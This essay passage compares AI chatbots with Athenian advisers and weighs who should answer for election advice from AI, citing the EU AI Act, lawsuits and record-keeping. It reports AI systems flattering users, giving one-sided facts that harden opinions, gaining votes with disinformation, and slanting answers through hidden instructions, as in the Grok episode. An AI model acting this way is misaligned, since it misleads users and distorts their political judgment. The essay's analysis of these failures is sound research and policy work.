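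Those quarrels were personal, but Rathje and colleagues found something similar in politics. In three experiments in 2025, they had 3,285 people discuss four political topics with chatbots that either validated or challenged their opinions. A short conversation with a validating chatbot made people more extreme and more certain in their views, while one with a challenging chatbot made them less so. People preferred the validating chatbots and chose them when they could. They thought these chatbots were unbiased and the challenging ones were very biased.

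The chatbots made opinions more extreme mainly by presenting a one-sided selection of facts, not by praising people. The praise explained why people enjoyed the conversation. A developer could therefore remove the praise and leave the more harmful one-sidedness in place.

That fits the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which users came to dislike the assistant that quietly disagreed with them. Diodotus would have recognised the problem, although Athenians could punish their advisers and these users could only stop using the assistant.

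To test what happens when speakers compete for an audience, El and Zou trained small open models in 2025 to write election messages for simulated voters, rewarding the messages that won votes. The models' share of the vote rose by 4.9%, but their messages contained 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, even though their instructions were to stay truthful. Simulated voters may be easier to please than real ones, so the direction of these changes matters more than their exact size.

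### How far developers have reduced it

Developers can make their models less flattering. OpenAI designed prompts to draw out flattery and reported that flattering replies fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to less than 6% with GPT-5, released in August 2025. In early measurements of real conversations, flattery fell by 69% in replies to free users and 75% in replies to paying users.

Many users complained that GPT-5 was cold and asked for GPT-4o back, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer, saying that its tests showed no increase in flattery. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Users had missed the older model's style and familiar personality as well as its flattery. Even so, the episode shows why a company might hesitate to make its chatbot franker than its rivals'.

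In December 2025 Anthropic reported that its newest models scored 70% to 85% lower for flattery than a model from that August. In a harder test, the new models took over real conversations where older ones had already gone wrong. They corrected course in only 10% to 37% of cases, so a model that rarely starts flattering may still fail to stop once flattery has begun.

Both companies evaluated their own models and have since replaced them. Their tests of political bias, described earlier, would not catch a chatbot that writes equally good essays for the left and the right but tells each user that his own side has the better case. To catch that, a tester would have to ask the same question many times while changing only what the user says about his politics.

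### Where the comparison with Athens fails

That test would have been impossible with an Athenian speaker, who could not give the same speech to two identical crowds. Developers can also retrain a model, which Athenians could not do with a speaker, to give less weight to users' ratings and more to accuracy. In a 2025 experiment with simulated shopping advice, Liang and colleagues trained models on ratings that took account of how a purchase had turned out. These models misled customers less than models trained on immediate ratings. Diodotus wanted listeners to feel the consequences of the advice they took, and this method builds some of those consequences into the rating. It would be much harder to use in politics, where the results of a vote may take years to appear and people disagree about what caused them.

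The modern problem is worse in other ways. An Athenian flatterer had to please thousands of people with the same speech, whereas a chatbot can tell a landlord that rent control is foolish and his tenant that it is fair, without either hearing what it told the other. The Assembly's mistakes were also public, and the Athenians were later ashamed of executing the generals. Someone whose chatbot has agreed with him for a year may never discover his mistakes.

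The comparison fits general assistants much better than campaigns' persuasion bots. A campaign wants to change minds, so it rewards its bot for doing that, whether or not voters enjoy the conversation. The bot may still use flattery to persuade them, but training a general assistant not to flatter would not make a campaign bot any more honest.

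## Deciding who answers for an AI system's advice

Diodotus complained that Athens punished advisers and never the people who listened to them. But the Athenians at least knew who their advisers were. When a chatbot persuades a voter, several people may have shaped what it wrote, and the chatbot has nothing a court could take away.

### What Athenian punishments took for granted

An Athenian prosecutor could easily find out who was responsible for a proposal, because the speaker had stood on a platform in front of thousands of people and every decree named its proposer. A chatbot's brand name is much less useful for identifying what produced a reply, because the company can replace the model behind it overnight and a campaign can add instructions that users never see. This problem can be solved if somebody makes the company record which version and which instructions produced each reply.

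The Athenians also relied on public scrutiny. A speaker who lied to the Assembly lied in front of his rivals, any of whom could answer him that day or prosecute him later. Only the user sees a conversation with a chatbot, and participants in the experiments described earlier hardly noticed false claims.

Punishment also depended on the speaker having something to lose. *Artificial Influence* (2023) observes that AI systems have no reputation to worry about. A developer can withdraw or retrain a model, which stops the bad advice more reliably than exile did, since exiles sometimes came back. But the threat of losing or changing the model deters only the people who profit from it, and nobody can recall an open model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

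In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. A Canadian tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument in February 2024 and ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt about 800 Canadian dollars.

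### Stand-ins and speechwriters

In Athens, too, some persuaders escaped the penalties for their advice. A politician could get a supporter to move his proposal, as Demosthenes reportedly did after Chaeronea, and still argue for it in the Assembly. Lyttkens and colleagues point out that he could even defend it in court if somebody indicted the mover.

Athens held the named mover responsible for a decree, whoever had thought of it. A court therefore did not have to find out whose idea it had been, and a stand-in had a good reason to read the decree before lending his name. But the man behind him kept his influence. A mover lost his citizen rights only after three convictions, so a politician with ten loyal friends could have lost twenty cases through them before any of them risked that penalty. Some men apparently lent their names for money. Apollodorus accused Stephanus, who had once prosecuted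 him, of doing so.

The most serious case was the oligarchic coup of 411. Thucydides says that Pisander openly moved the proposal to hand over power, but that Antiphon had planned the coup. Antiphon avoided speaking in public because the crowd distrusted his cleverness, though nobody was better at helping others with their speeches. When the oligarchs fell, the Athenians tried and executed him. The charge concerned an embassy to Sparta that he had joined himself, so they convicted him of something he had done in his own name.

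Antiphon also wrote speeches for other people to deliver in court. Litigants normally had to speak for themselves, and those who could afford it bought a speech and learned it. A law punished people who took money to speak for another man, but not those who only wrote the words. If the case failed, the client paid the fine. Demosthenes, a speechwriter before he was a politician, is said to have written for both sides of a feud between Apollodorus and a banker. Plutarch compares this to selling daggers from the same shop to two enemies.

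Making the client answer for the speech was reasonable, because he had read every word and could have refused to say it. A politician who reads out a speech drafted by AI is in the same position, but a campaign that runs a chatbot will never read most of what it tells voters. I think the campaign's choice to speak through something it cannot check line by line is a reason to hold it responsible rather than excuse it.

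### Four candidates for liability

| Who might answer | What they can control | What they can know | What a penalty would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, built-in safeguards and access to its own service | How often the model is wrong in tests, but not what a campaign does with a downloaded copy | Every product that uses the model |
| Deployer | The chatbot's instructions, the facts it receives and whom it contacts | Local rules, voters' complaints and the replies, if it keeps them | How carefully it checks the chatbot before and during a campaign |
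| Politician who adopts AI-drafted advice | Whether to use the draft | What the draft says and whether anybody checked it | Whether he checks it before speaking |
| User | Whether to act on the answer or pass it on | What she asked, but little about where the answer came from | Mostly whether people ask at all |

Courts already hold lawyers to the rule that whoever signs an AI draft must answer for it. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Judges around the world have since dealt with hundreds of similar filings. The rule makes clear who is to blame, but some lawyers still don't check what they sign. Politicians may be even less careful, since no judge checks the sources in their speeches.

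Developers have the widest reach, but they can easily avoid liability by making their models refuse questions about elections. Voters would then lose the models' right answers along with the wrong ones.

### A wrong closing time

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) mentions that people often ask chatbots when, where and how to vote. Suppose a campaign's bot texts a voter to ask for her support, and she asks when the polls close. The bot says nine o'clock, but they close at eight. She arrives at half past eight and cannot vote.

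**The voter** has already lost her vote, and fining her would be absurd. She could have checked the official website, but she had no particular reason to doubt the answer. If she forwarded it to her neighbours in good faith, a penalty would mainly discourage people from helping each other vote. Someone who knew the time was wrong and spread it anyway might deserve one.

**The campaign** could have prevented the mistake most easily. It knew where the election was, and it could have given the bot the correct voting hours or told it to answer questions about them only with a link to the election office. A penalty would give it a reason to spend an hour doing so. The campaign should pay the penalty even if nobody meant to deceive the voter. Ordering the bot to give rivals' supporters the wrong time should be a crime.

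**The developer** might share the blame, depending on where the mistake came from. If the campaign had pasted in the hours from the last election, the model repeated the campaign's mistake. But if the model changed correct hours, and the developer knew from its tests that this happened often, the developer should have warned its customers or fixed the model. Developers already take some precautions in their own products. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Claude's elections data integration* (2026), people who ask about polling places on Claude.ai see a banner sending them to TurboVote, a nonpartisan information service. A campaign's bot that used the same model would not show the banner unless the campaign built one.

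The candidate is responsible for the bot if she runs the campaign that deployed it. If an independent group deployed it without telling her, she should answer only for what she said herself, for example if she spoke at a rally and repeated the wrong time the bot gave.

Nobody can divide the blame this way without the instructions, the model version and the conversation. A court that has only the voter's account will probably blame whoever is easiest to find.

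Just before New Hampshire's 2024 presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had ordered the calls and paid a magician $150 to make the recording. Kramer had worked for one of Biden's rivals, whose campaign said it knew nothing about the calls. A federal agency fined Kramer $6 million under rules against faking a caller's number. The phone company that carried the calls paid $1 million, and the company whose software reportedly produced the voice paid nothing. In 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of the criminal charges, which included voter suppression.

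A penalty also has to be large enough to make up for the cases nobody discovers. Athens could fine a bribed speaker ten times the bribe, so a bribe would lose him money on average if his chance of conviction was better than one in ten. If only one misled voter in fifty complains, the fine for each proven case would have to be more than fifty times what a campaign gains, or saves on checking, per misled voter.

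### The Grok episode

In May 2025 users of X, Elon Musk's social network, noticed that its chatbot, Grok, kept bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck showed it a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got an answer about attacks on white farmers. Musk had often made similar claims, which South Africa's government strongly denies.

Grok's developer, Musk's company xAI, gave its explanation nearly two days after the trouble began. Newsday (2025) reported that an employee had changed Grok's instructions at 3:15 a.m. without the required review. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI had also blamed an employee that February for instructing Grok to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump.

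Nobody outside xAI could have prevented this. The users had asked about baseball and video games, and xAI both developed Grok and ran it on X. The company did not publicly name the employee who changed Grok's instructions. But xAI should answer to the public no matter who made the change, because it decides who can edit those instructions. Otherwise a company could shift blame onto its staff, as Athenian politicians did with their friends, whether or not xAI did so here.

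People noticed the change because it was clumsy. When asked what had happened, Grok produced an instruction to bring up the subject even in reply to unrelated questions, although AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* warns that Grok may have made this text up. An instruction to mention the subject only when somebody asked about South Africa might have gone unnoticed for months. It would not have required retraining the model, and a test run the week before the change would have missed it.

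xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions and every change to them. It also promised a team to watch around the clock for problems that its automated systems missed, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. That July, Grok began posting antisemitic remarks, and xAI blamed instructions that included a line about not being afraid to offend people. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line did not appear anywhere in the published history. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, so readers could not be sure that it matched what Grok was running.

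A slant may arise without any instruction. In another July post, Willison (2025) quoted xAI's explanation of why Grok looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. The model had reasoned that it had no opinions but was built by xAI, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said. Publishing a model's instructions would not reveal this kind of slant, or one that a company had deliberately trained into the model. In *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, the researcher Renée DiResta therefore wants companies to disclose when they have adjusted a model by hand because of a news story, a regulator's inquiry or an executive's decision.

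Few companies publish even the instructions they give their chatbots. The Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) reports that in November 2025 xAI and Anthropic published them for their own chatbots, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and three Chinese developers did not. Anthropic's policy does not cover products that other firms build on its models, such as a chatbot for a political campaign.

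### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between developers and deployers. The developer of a high-risk system has the duties described earlier. The deployer has to follow the developer's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. From December 2027, when these rules start to apply, a company that breaks them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

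The European Commission has drafted guidelines on which AI systems used in elections count as high-risk. According to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked*, a chatbot that tries to win voters' support for a candidate counts, whether a party, an agency or an advocacy group uses it. So does a tool that recommends a party based on a voter's answers. Software that only generates campaign material does not count, because voters do not interact with it directly.

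An AI speechwriter would therefore still not count as high-risk. A system that texted a voter the wrong closing time for the polls would be high-risk, but the same model would not be if it put that time in a leaflet for the candidate to hand out. This distinction is defensible only if election law holds the candidate responsible for the leaflet.

A general assistant stays outside the category if it has sufficient safeguards, such as replying that it cannot give voting advice. The European Partnership for Democracy wants the Commission to say more clearly which safeguards are enough. The Commission is due to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

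The EU's code of practice for the most capable models also requires developers to assign responsibility inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and checking that it is done properly. Assigning these roles should make it harder to blame a nameless employee. However, the code covers only large-scale risks, and one slanted instruction might not count as one.

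None of these rules compensates the voter who arrived too late. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to obtain evidence and prove their case, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for a new liability law, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough.

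A separate directive on defective products must be part of national law by 9 December 2026. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), it makes a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand liable for injuries to people, even if the company was not at fault, but not for financial losses. A lost vote is not an injury of this kind, so the company would not be liable for that either.

### Lawsuits against developers

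In 2023 *Artificial Influence* reported no known major liability case that had succeeded against an AI company. Courts have since allowed some cases to proceed, but the results are mixed. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled against the radio host Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he was accused of embezzlement. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and had not believed the claim, and Walters could not show that it had harmed him. A campaign could try to protect itself with similar warnings, though a voter who lost her vote because of its AI system's advice could show harm.

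The same month, a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, over the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son. The judge would not rule at that stage that the chatbot's words were protected speech. The company and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court decided the question. OpenAI faces similar claims, including one that the parents of sixteen-year-old Adam Raine brought in August 2025.

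These cases concern reputation and physical harm, not political advice. A voter persuaded by a misleading argument would find it much harder to win a case, because she would have to show what she would have done otherwise and how the argument had harmed her. Election authorities are better placed to act, since they do not need to prove that any particular person changed her vote.

### Records of private conversations

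Everyone in the Assembly heard the same speeches. Because chatbots talk to people separately, someone outside those conversations has to find out what the chatbots tell people.

One way to detect hidden persuasion is to ask a chatbot the same questions repeatedly and look for changes in its answers, where Velez and colleagues point out that such persuasion must show up. This doesn't require voters' private messages, but it can take many conversations. Their persuasive assistant brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, so a tester having similar ones would need 87 for a 95% chance of seeing even one mention, and one mention would prove little. The researchers also fed real users' earlier messages to the assistant to see how often its hidden instructions would have made it raise the subject. An auditor who had the old and new instructions could test the same messages under each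 set and compare the replies.

Researchers could study real conversations instead. Anthropic analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in September 2026, using a method designed to protect privacy. People asked for a voting recommendation in only about 25 of them. With so few, an even split between two parties would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. A random sample could therefore miss a considerable slant in the answers that matter most, and researchers would need to search far more private conversations to find enough of them.

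Keeping records of conversations can put users' privacy at risk. In 2006 the internet company AOL released 20 million searches by about 650,000 users without their names, and reporters soon identified a widow in Georgia from hers. People tell chatbots much more than they type into a search box. The records may also be used for purposes other than the one they were kept for. In 2025 the judge in a copyright case brought by The New York Times made OpenAI keep conversations that users had deleted, and later ordered it to give the newspaper's lawyers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

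People may also stop asking questions if they think someone is watching. The legal scholar Jon Penney found that fewer people read terrorism-related Wikipedia articles after the 2013 revelations about government surveillance. A voter might avoid asking a chatbot about abortion or an extremist party if she thought an official could later read the conversation.

For campaign bots, a public archive could avoid most of this by leaving out information about voters. It would contain the sponsor's name, every version of the bot's instructions and the number of conversations. The campaign would also have to let anyone talk to the bot, including its opponents. Because a dishonest campaign might make the bot behave better with strangers than with the voters it had chosen, the campaign would also have to keep sealed logs that a court could open if a voter complained.

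Even a limited archive could conflict with free-speech law in the United States. Maryland once required websites, including those of newspapers, to publish records of the political advertisements they carried. In 2019 a federal appeals court blocked the state from enforcing the requirement against a group of newspapers. A rule that applied only to campaigns would be easier to defend, but it would still make campaigns reveal their methods of persuasion to their rivals.

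Voters could keep records too. The law could require a campaign's bot to offer each voter a digitally signed copy of the whole conversation, so that the campaign could not later deny what the bot had written. An opponent might still coax the bot into a foolish reply and publish it, but the signed copy would also show what he had written to get that reply. A voter who published her copy would give up only her own privacy.
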